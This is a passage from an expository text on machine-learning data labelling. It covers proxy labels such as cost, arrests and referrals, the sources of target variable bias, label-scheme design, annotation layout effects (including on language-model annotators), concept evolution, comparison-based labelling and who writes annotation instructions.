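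They then trained three models on two-thirds of the patients, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs. Another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays). The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
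| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label but was only a few percentage points behind on the others. However, the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, so a developer who compared only accuracy might have missed how much the choice of label mattered.

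Doctors did little to correct the original scores, although they could see information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

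The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This tested the scores on existing data, so it does not show whether any patient became healthier.

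A count of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome, and it shares a weakness with cost. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and people who rarely see a doctor are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. If this affects Black patients more, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) later tested AEquity, a method for choosing between labels that examines how readily a model can learn each one for each group of patients. The candidates were again total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and making up 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could therefore run such a comparison before paying for a full model.

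An evaluation can also use more than one outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the outcome as a pair, such as a patient's chronic illnesses and cost of care in the next year. An evaluator can then measure accuracy on one and fairness on the other.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation of construct validity as a label. This is plausible if the evaluation only checks whether costs are well measured and predictable. But cost failed a comparison of how ill patients are at equal scores, which is also a test of construct validity as Jacobs and Wallach use the term.

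### Five sources of bias

Cost was a poor label because it did not measure need equally well for everyone. A recorded outcome can also mislead because of decisions people made before it was recorded. Guerdan and colleagues call systematic differences between the target construct Y* and the proxy label Y "target variable bias", and they identify five sources of it. They describe each source with arrows from causes to effects. In their notation, D is a decision, such as whether to grant bail, X is the features the model can use, and Z is information that the decision-maker may have had but the model does not.

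Outcome measurement error arises between the construct and the record of it, the arrow Y* → Y. Examples include using cost as a label for need and using a manager's review as a label for job performance, since a manager who dislikes an employee may give good work a bad review.

The other four sources all involve decision dependency. They do not arise for a model that estimates the nutritional content of a meal, because no decision changes what the meal already contains.

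Intervention effects are the decision's effects on the construct (D → Y*) and on its proxy (D → Y). Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve their health but raise their costs, which would move the construct and its proxy in opposite directions. A school offering tutoring, like the child-welfare hotline, needs to predict what would happen without its help, whereas a bank needs to predict which applicants would default if they got a loan.

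Selective labels also come from D → Y* and D → Y, but the decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a child-welfare agency sees whether a child goes into foster care only in the cases it investigates.

Selection bias comes from X → D or Z → D, because past decision-makers did not choose people at random. If judges rarely released defendants who had missed an earlier hearing, the data contain few outcomes for such people. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models of rearrest perform worse for groups that judges have historically denied bail.

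Confounding occurs when Z affects both the decision and the outcome (Z → D and Z → Y*, Y). Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, but 50 of them tell the loan officer about a secure new job. Two of these 50 would default, compared with 10 of the other 50. The officer lends only to the 50 with new jobs and does not record why. The bank's data then show a 4% default rate for such files, but the rate would be 12% if all 100 applicants received loans. A model trained on the data would underestimate the risk of default for the next applicant with the same file.

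One remedy that Guerdan and colleagues list relies on some decision-makers approving more cases than others. If a bank assigns applications at random and one officer approves nearly all of them, the bank can learn from that officer's records what happens to people whom stricter colleagues would reject. This helps with outcomes that are missing because of the decisions, but not with measurement error. If default is a poor measure of creditworthiness, it is just as poor for the lenient officer's cases.

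### Arrests as a label for crime

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, more than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools in decisions about defendants. The tools are meant to predict crime, but their developers usually have only records of arrests or convictions. Many people who commit offences are never arrested, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, write that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes.

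Courts and prisons in the UK also use tools that predict rearrest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best model is just under 70% accurate over one or two years, which it considers weak given how common rearrest is. It also criticises the common argument that such tools are racially unbiased because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. Any tool that uses only those three facts will pass this test. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's members will have worse arrest records than other people who behave the same way, and the tool will give them higher scores. Some tools can also use police intelligence, but this may introduce further bias.

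The best-known dispute about such scores concerns COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were almost twice as likely as White ones to have received a higher-risk score. Critics replied that the gap partly reflected Black defendants' longer arrest records, which help predict reoffending. They also argued that equalizing the error rates would reduce accuracy and so put the public at risk.

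Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the claim that making a model fairer makes it worse at predicting crime. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the COMPAS data and report that models trained on the data increase that bias. If the rearrest records are biased, a model adjusted for fairness may match them less closely without being worse at predicting crime. They think such a model could even be better at predicting violent crime.

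They are right that lower accuracy on rearrest does not prove lower accuracy on crime, but it does not prove that accuracy on crime stays the same either. Whether it does depends on how the chance of arrest for a given offence differs between groups, which arrest records alone cannot show. Both sides therefore need evidence from outside the records, or an assumption in its place.

### Referrals as a label for child abuse

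The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Andrus and Gilbert (2019) explain in *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement* that the county can rarely confirm abuse except when a child dies or nearly dies. Such cases are too few to train a model with 287 variables, so the tool predicts two more common outcomes: whether somebody will refer the child to the county again, and whether the child will be placed outside the home.

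Both outcomes depend on other people. A second referral requires a neighbour, teacher or relative to notice something and report it, and the authorities decide on placement. Andrus and Gilbert worry that the families most in need of help may be invisible to the county. A child who is badly treated in an isolated household might never be reported a second time, and would then be labelled safe in the training data.

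The opposite error is also possible. Coston notes that critics of child-welfare algorithms have asked whether the tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services. A mother who attends a county clinic meets more people who might report her than one who can afford a private doctor. Predicting referrals more accurately would not fix either error, because the model would only get better at finding the families people report.

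### When an extra feature makes a model worse

When a label is a proxy, adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of what people actually care about, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers risk this when they give a model every feature they have, which they often do because they expect it to learn to ignore the useless ones.

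Their main example is arrest as a proxy for offending, with neighbourhood as the extra feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people with criminal records commit an average of six offences a year wherever they live. Police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily patrolled district, and for one in five in a lightly patrolled district. Two men, one from each district, were each arrested twice last year. At those rates, the man from the heavily patrolled district must have committed four offences, and the other man ten.

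Now suppose that the number of offences each man commits next year will be halfway between last year's number and the average of six. The man from the heavily patrolled district will commit five offences, which should lead to 2.5 arrests. The other man will commit eight, which should lead to 1.6. A model that uses only their past arrests gives both men the same score. A model that also uses the district predicts their arrests more accurately, but gives the higher score to the man who will commit fewer offences.

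The general result concerns models that predict the proxy as well as their features allow. Let X be the existing features and W the extra one, and measure each model's error by its average squared distance from the true outcome, Y*. In this notation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

error with W − error without W = G − 2C.

G is the amount by which W reduces the average squared error in predicting the proxy, so it is never negative. C is the average covariance, among cases with the same X, between the true outcome and the prediction that uses W. C is positive if, among these cases, those with higher predictions tend to have higher true outcomes. If C is zero or negative and W changes the predictions at all, adding W makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

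The condition is simpler when the prediction is linear in W. Developers should then leave W out if, among cases with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. In the example, people in the heavily patrolled district have more future arrests than others with the same record but commit fewer future offences.

Opposite signs are enough to make a feature harmful. The equation implies that W also does harm when C is positive but less than half of G. In the straight-line case, this happens when the feature's relationship with the true outcome has the same sign as its relationship with the proxy but is less than half as steep.

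A developer can usually calculate the feature W's correlation with the proxy from the data, but not its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The first model was better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the second was better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

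Health data allow a more direct test, since they include measures of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with all 150 available features and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients whatever the size of the programme, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only cost as a label could therefore improve its choice of patients by removing features.

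However, removing race or other demographic features does not always improve an algorithm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes an algorithm that used family history, which was recorded less completely for Black participants, to predict disease. Without race as a feature, the algorithm underestimated their risk. Adding race made the predictions better calibrated and raised the share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Race helped here because the main fault was in a feature and the model could use race to compensate for it, but when the fault is in the label, including race may help the model reproduce it.

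### When a recorded outcome is good enough

Recorded outcomes are plentiful and take little effort to collect. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm could check its scores against data from 3.7 million patients. Doctors would have needed about 308,000 hours to rate those patients' needs, at five minutes per patient. Their ratings might also have been biased. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including their pain tolerance.

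Some recorded outcomes depend on human judgement, although they are supposed to be free of annotators' opinions. A missed loan payment involves little judgement, but an arrest or a foster placement depends on the judgement of a police officer, caseworker or court. These people did not think of themselves as labelling data, and the dataset may not record who they were or what standard they applied.

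A recorded outcome is easiest to defend as a label when it is what the decision-maker wants to know. An insurer setting next year's budget, for example, needs to predict costs, whatever caused them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was also a reasonable label for care management programmes, because one of their aims was to save money. The Society of Actuaries likewise judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and that they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better label than total costs, even for a hospital that cared only about money.

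A proxy can also work well if its errors are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of all the features, adding features does no harm and generally helps. The errors in the cost data varied with race and past spending, so they did not meet this condition.

Past decisions can still spoil a label that meets either of these conditions. Default may be exactly what a bank wants to predict, but its records don't show whether the people it turned away would have defaulted.

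A developer can check whether a label is good enough by asking what would still be wrong if the model predicted it perfectly, which is the idea behind the Oracle Test. The developer can also compare the model's scores with several other outcomes. Sometimes the label can be corrected using measurements that the recording process did not affect.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to losses from natural disasters. American counties report the damage after a storm or flood, but some have more capacity than others to inspect it, so reported losses can differ from true ones. The method first estimates each event's severity from sensor measurements, which do not depend on the inspectors, and then compares reported losses from events of similar severity. If two similar storms led to reports of $10 million in one county and $6 million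 in another, the method might attribute the $4 million difference to reporting. That would be a mistake if the second county had sturdier houses and the method had no data on them.

Something similar is possible for a few offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues, who used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people sped in different neighbourhoods. Even after accounting for these estimates, Cai and colleagues found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods. Phones can record a driver's speed whether or not a police officer is watching, but there is no comparable sensor for burglary or fraud.

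## Defining the categories and wording the question

When no usable record exists, people have to apply the labels, and someone must first tell them which labels are allowed and what each one means. The label scheme is the set of labels, along with their definitions and instructions. Small changes to the scheme can change the data considerably, even when the examples stay the same.

### How many categories

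The researchers who trained a model to sort Martian terrain first labelled the images with 14 types, then merged these into 5, which let them compare the two sets. If they had started with 5, they would have had to label the images again to get 14, because a coarse label doesn't show which finer type an image belongs to. A project that has the resources should therefore collect finer labels than it needs and merge them later. Finer labels take more work because annotators have more boundaries to learn, and the rare categories may have too few examples to train on.

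Merging categories early can lose information, as it did in a popular dataset of mushrooms. According to Högberg and colleagues, its labels came from a field guide to North American mushrooms, which left the edibility of some unknown. The dataset has only two labels, "edible" and "poisonous", and its maker put the unknown mushrooms under "poisonous" with no record of which ones they were.

Labeling mushrooms "poisonous" when experts were unsure about them was sensible if the model was going to advise people on what to eat, since someone could die from eating a mushroom wrongly labeled "edible" but would only miss a meal if a safe one were labeled "poisonous". But researchers have used the mushroom dataset for decades as a general test of learning methods. A model that predicts every "poisonous" label correctly has partly learned which mushrooms the experts were unsure about, and its test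 score doesn't show how much of its success comes from this.

People designing a labelling scheme must also decide whether one example can have two labels. In a well-known collection of 25,000 tweets, hate speech and offensive language were mutually exclusive categories, so a tweet that was both could have only one of the labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, considered this too restrictive and too hard for annotators, so they allowed both labels when they relabelled some of the tweets.

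### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A school that wants software to enforce its dress code could ask annotators whether each outfit breaks the code. Or it could ask them only factual questions, such as whether the skirt is short, and have a program apply the rule to the answers. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule, and 20 online workers judged each item under each method. Workers in the factual group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker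 answered yes to any of the three. Workers in the normative group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.

The factual method produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the photographs. This rose to 63.3% among photographs where at least a fifth of the workers in the factual group disagreed with the rest.

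Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and reported more false violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20–40% label noise is added to the training data, or when 50–95% of the data is removed. For comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while switching the small model to normative labels improved it by 5.5%, although results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

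Lack of context did not explain the factual group's different verdicts, even though a photograph of bare shoulders looks different to someone who knows that the setting is an office. A third group learned the context and still answered only factual questions, and its verdicts also differed from the normative group's. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the features.

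Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation. They did not test this directly, and part of the gap may come from how the answers are combined. If workers wrongly say "yes" to an absent feature 5% of the time, and a violation needs only one "yes" out of three, about 14% of items with none of the features will count as violations. The normative group was also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which suggests that combining the answers does not explain the whole gap. But someone who has already found one reason for a verdict has little need to report another, which weakens this evidence.

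The better question depends on the model's purpose. If a platform wants software to decide as its moderators would, it should show annotators the rule and ask for a verdict. A developer might still prefer factual questions, hoping to remove prejudice from the verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this works, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a group of people probably matters little. However, their rules were fictional, and nobody suffered from a wrong answer. Inspectors or judges who see the consequences of their decisions might be more or less lenient than online workers.

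### One belief or many

Annotators who see the same rule can still read it differently, so a project also has to decide whether it wants their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Prescriptive instructions set out one belief, such as a company's definition of hate speech, and ask every annotator to apply it. Descriptive instructions ask annotators what they personally think, as a survey would. (Balagopalan and colleagues also use the word "descriptive", but for their factual questions.)

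Röttger and colleagues gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

The experiment measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

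κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Annotators in the descriptive group agreed 73.9% of the time, but κ was only 0.20. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. The prescriptive group reached 93.7% agreement and a κ of 0.78.

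The control group had 72.5% agreement and a κ of 0.15, no better than the annotators who gave their own opinions. Asking annotators to apply "the criteria" evidently achieves little unless the criteria are detailed. Many projects give annotators about as much guidance as this group had. Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither properly represent the range of opinion nor follow any one standard.

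High agreement among annotators is evidence that their labels are reliable, but not that they are valid. Twenty people would agree almost perfectly if hate speech were defined as any post containing a word from a fixed list.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive instructions for content moderation, where a company has to apply the same policy to everyone. They make quality control easier, since a disagreement means that someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders who can read the guidelines can also object to them. But no guidelines can cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, according to a 2021 leak. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that full guidelines are often impractical even for concepts that seem simple. Annotators then fill the gaps in different ways,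 and a project that screens out workers for disagreeing may reject people who did nothing wrong.

Descriptive instructions are better for finding out how opinions differ. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. Such studies need many annotators for each example. One project that Röttger and colleagues mention recruited 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. Descriptive labels also make errors hard to spot, because an odd answer may be a sincere opinion.

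Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even Röttger's prescriptive group was answering a factual question. Asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking whether it breaks the platform's rules, but annotators may be more lenient when asked about the rules. A platform that wants to automate removals should probably give annotators detailed guidelines and also ask them directly whether each post breaks the rules.

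### Screens, order and examples

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual questions. Kern and colleagues looked for similar effects in labelling. They asked 917 American annotators to label tweets for offensive language and for hate speech, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions, and every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets.

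| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind, probably in part because annotators could tick one box and move on, much as survey respondents settle for a good-enough answer. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, each question got fewer positive answers when it came second, perhaps because the annotators were tired.

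The layout had less effect on the models trained on these labels. Kern and colleagues tested each model on labels from all five layouts and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative examples. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. A developer might accept that difference, but the layout is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to report how much of a platform's content is offensive, because the answer could be 52% or 59% depending on the layout, and the experiment cannot show which is closer to the truth.

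Language models that label text are also sensitive to layout, but in different ways from people. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model answered the two questions together, whether it saw one tweet at a time or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Asking both questions together had lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points. For the models, asking them together with the offensive-language question first raised that share by 2.7 points on average. A layout that works well with people therefore needs testing again before it is used with a language model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that even swapping the order of two texts can change which one a model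 chooses.

Running the same version repeatedly does not reveal the problem. When Reiter and colleagues ran one model several times on one version, it nearly always gave the same labels, with a median κ of 0.91, but between versions the median fell to 0.76. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive tweets would be 1.5 percentage points either way, but it rose to about 11 points once they included the variation between runs and versions. They recommend labelling the same items with at least two reasonable versions. This is an easy first step towards having several ground truths for the same task, which Högberg and colleagues want for machine learning in general.

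The examples in the instructions can influence people as well. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which paid workers had written questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of a benchmark's examples followed a single pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one benchmark about time, all three examples on the length of events used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions on that subject, although they could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration". When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the patterns were much rarer.

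This can make a model look better than it is, because the test questions follow the same patterns as the training questions. Smaller models that Parmar and colleagues trained only on questions with the usual pattern scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on similar test questions and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was much narrower for larger models and for those trained on all the questions. Showing workers more samples did not necessarily help, so Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random selection from a varied and growing pool.

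These workers wrote examples, whereas most annotators label existing ones. Something similar probably happens in labelling. If every sample of hate speech in the instructions contains a slur, annotators may look for slurs and miss a politely worded threat. But Parmar and colleagues did not test this.

### Definitions that change during labelling

Even someone who writes their own definition may not stick to it. A person labelling web pages as "about travel" may begin with a clear idea of what that means, then revise it after coming across a page of advice for people moving abroad. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this gradual change in a labeller's idea of a category "concept evolution". In the study that led to their structured labelling method, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200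 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed about 37 labels each.

Carelessness could explain some of these changes, but careless slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, more pages moved one way than the other, by a statistically significant margin. These experts seem to have moved the boundary of the category.

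Changing a category's definition during labeling is a problem because standard learning methods assume that the labels define one fixed concept (*Machine Teaching*, 2017). If an annotator accepts pages for expatriates in the first week and rejects them in the third, the model receives contradictory examples, and the data contains no record of why they conflict.

Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling as a remedy. The annotator sorts pages into "yes", "no" and "could be", but can also group similar pages and name each group, for example "moving abroad". An annotator who later changes their mind about a group can move all its pages at once. In their experiments, people labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling.

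Organisations also revise their definitions on purpose, and then have to decide what to do with the old labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) separates the affected examples into those a program can relabel exactly and those that need human judgement, and has people label only a selection of the second group. If a clinic lowers its cut-off for fever from 38.0 to 37.8 degrees, a program can correct every old label, provided the clinic stored the temperatures and not just the labels. If a platform decides that mocking someone's accent now counts as hateful, somebody has to reread the posts. Neither method can repair the mushroom dataset unless someone goes back to the field guide, because the dataset's maker did not keep the third category or a list of the mushrooms in it.

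### Comparing examples instead of categorising them

Some categories have boundaries that seem impossible to define precisely. Neurologists who assess multiple sclerosis, a disease that affects movement, watch patients do exercises such as touching their nose, and usually score symptoms such as tremor from 0 to 4. In *Setwise Comparison*, Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (2016) needed labels of this kind to train ASSESS MS, which judges movement from video.

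Four clinicians labelled 100 videos, explained their criteria to one another and agreed on a score for each. Each then scored several hundred videos, including some of the original 100, at about three seconds per video. On the repeated videos, they gave the agreed score only 23% to 69% of the time. Better instructions would probably not have helped much, because these were specialists who had settled the right answers together.

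The project then showed neurologists two videos at a time and asked which patient was more disabled, or whether they were equal, so the neurologists didn't have to decide where a score of 1 ends and a 2 begins. Eleven neurologists compared 50 videos, and their rankings had an intraclass correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rankings also distinguished at least one extra level of disability within each of the old scores, which matters because doctors want to track the disease over time.

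But comparing every pair takes too long. For n videos there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 videos and 44,850 for 300. The neurologists spent between 87 and 146 minutes on the 50 videos, and 300 videos would have taken more than 37 hours.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore had neurologists sort eight videos at a time from least to most disabled, with ties allowed. Three videos in each set also appeared in another set, which let TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rank video game players, combine the sets into one ranking. TrueSkill treats each set as a game between eight players and adjusts its estimate for each video according to which others that video ranked above. If video A ranks above B in one set and B ranks above C in another, the algorithm can infer that A probably ranks above C, although nobody has compared the two.

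In a trial with eight neurologists and 40 videos, sorting sets took an average of 24 minutes, compared with 78 minutes for comparing pairs. Sarkar and colleagues had expected the faster method to be less consistent, but the neurologists agreed more when sorting sets, with a correlation of 0.83 instead of 0.70. The trial was small, all the neurologists worked at the same hospital, and the two methods were compared only with each other. The evidence that either is more consistent than the 0–4 scale comes from the project's earlier attempts, which used different measures of agreement.

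Comparisons work well when examples differ mainly by degree along one dimension and small differences matter. They would not help sort terrain into sand and bedrock, which differ in kind. A ranking also doesn't show where to draw a line. If a clinic treats everyone above a certain level of disability, a neurologist still has to say which videos show patients above it, although labelling a few videos along the ranking may be enough.

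### Who writes the instructions

Annotators seldom have much say in any of these choices. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Annotators there took their questions to a reviewer or team leader, who passed difficult ones up the hierarchy until they reached the client. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at these and similar companies what "quality" meant, all of them said more or less that it meant doing what the client expects.

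In one project, the team in Sofia outlined damage to cars in photographs and graded its severity. The annotator who managed the work did not know what the client would use it for, though the company's founder thought it was for an insurance app. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose of the labels cannot warn the client if, for example, the severity scale is based on the size of a dent, which has little to do with the cost of repairing it.

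The team in Buenos Aires once had the chance to define its own categories, for vehicles entering a petrol station. It began with five, including cars, buses and trucks, and soon had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The client still influenced these choices, even without giving instructions. The team was competing for a contract, and its quality analyst said they tried to guess "what the client would value the most".

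Clients have a reasonable claim to decide much about the categories and the wording of the question. A prescriptive scheme is supposed to apply one standard, and the client usually knows best what the product needs. Several annotators also told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier.

That defence is weaker when the labels describe people. For a facial recognition project, a client told the team in Sofia to label each face as male or female, assign it an age group, and choose its ethnicity from seven options: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no option for people from the Middle East, where the company's annotators came from. The annotators told Miceli and colleagues that the task was easy, and the manager could not remember anyone asking a question about it. The founder said that if the annotators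 were in doubt, they would ask the client, because "we usually obey everything that they say".

Measuring agreement between annotators would probably not have exposed the missing category, because annotators who follow the same list can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person in the photograph. Someone outside the project could notice the omission by reading the instructions, which is the advantage Röttger and colleagues claim for prescriptive schemes. But the client in the car project would not let Miceli and colleagues publish its labels, which it regarded as a competitive advantage. Miceli and colleagues want clients as well as labelling companies to document the instructions the client gave, whose reasoning lay behind the categories, and who settled disagreements, because the annotators often don't know.

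## Choosing who applies the labels and handling their disagreement

Once a project has settled its label scheme, it has to choose who applies it, and different people may honestly choose different labels. Suppose a platform wants to label a comment under a photograph of a wheelchair user on a mountain path: "So brave, I'd have given up on life." The commenter knows whether she meant it kindly, and a discrimination lawyer knows whether it breaks the law. A hundred online workers can show how ordinary readers take it, and wheelchair users know how it feels to get such comments.

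### What each labeller can know

People usually know more than outsiders do about their own private states, such as feelings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts and compared these labels with outsiders' labels. The outsiders often missed the emotions the writers had reported, though human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) made a similar comparison in customer-service conversations. Agreement between customers and outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Customers sometimes reported that no label on the list fitted their emotion, but the outside annotators never chose that option.

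A review's star rating is an easy label of this kind to collect, because the review's author supplies it. But people may misreport facts about themselves, like the daters who overstate their height, and there are some things they cannot know. For example, a patient can report that a lump hurts but not whether it is malignant.

Experts can often answer that sort of question, but they make mistakes. Högberg and colleagues criticise the common views of the expert labeller as an oracle who is always right and as a sensor that records neutrally. Radiologists disagree with one another, and a radiologist may read the same image differently on another day.

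Crowd workers are better suited to questions that need only common knowledge, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. They can also show how general readers react to a sentence, as long as they resemble those readers. Members of an affected group may recognise an insult that other people miss. But members don't all agree, and there may be too few of them to label a large dataset.

### Medical experts without their usual methods

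Experts can lose part of their advantage when they label data. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of observation in the radiology department of a large American hospital. The department's managers, most of them practising radiologists, were evaluating five AI tools. One estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer. All five had impressive published results, such as an AU-ROC of 0.989 for the bone-age tool. But in trials at the hospital, where the brain tool included half of a patient's scalp in its outline of a tumour, all five disappointed the managers.

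Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing the answer an expert writes down, such as "malignant" ("know-what"), from how the expert gets there ("know-how"). Getting there may involve comparing the image with last year's, reading the patient's history, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. A label records only the answer, and the labelling task may prevent the expert from using the usual methods. The radiologists who read images for the mammogram tool did not see the patients' earlier images, because its developers wanted people and software to have the same information. In ordinary practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to check earlier images.

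This explanation only partly fits the five tools. Lebovitz and colleagues list biopsy results as the labels for the mammogram tool, so the radiologists' readings may have served mainly as a comparison. The labels for the ultrasound tool came from pathology or a one-year follow-up. The hospital also judged the tools largely against its own radiologists' opinions, so a poor result could mean that the tool was wrong, that the radiologists were wrong, or that two hospitals used different standards.

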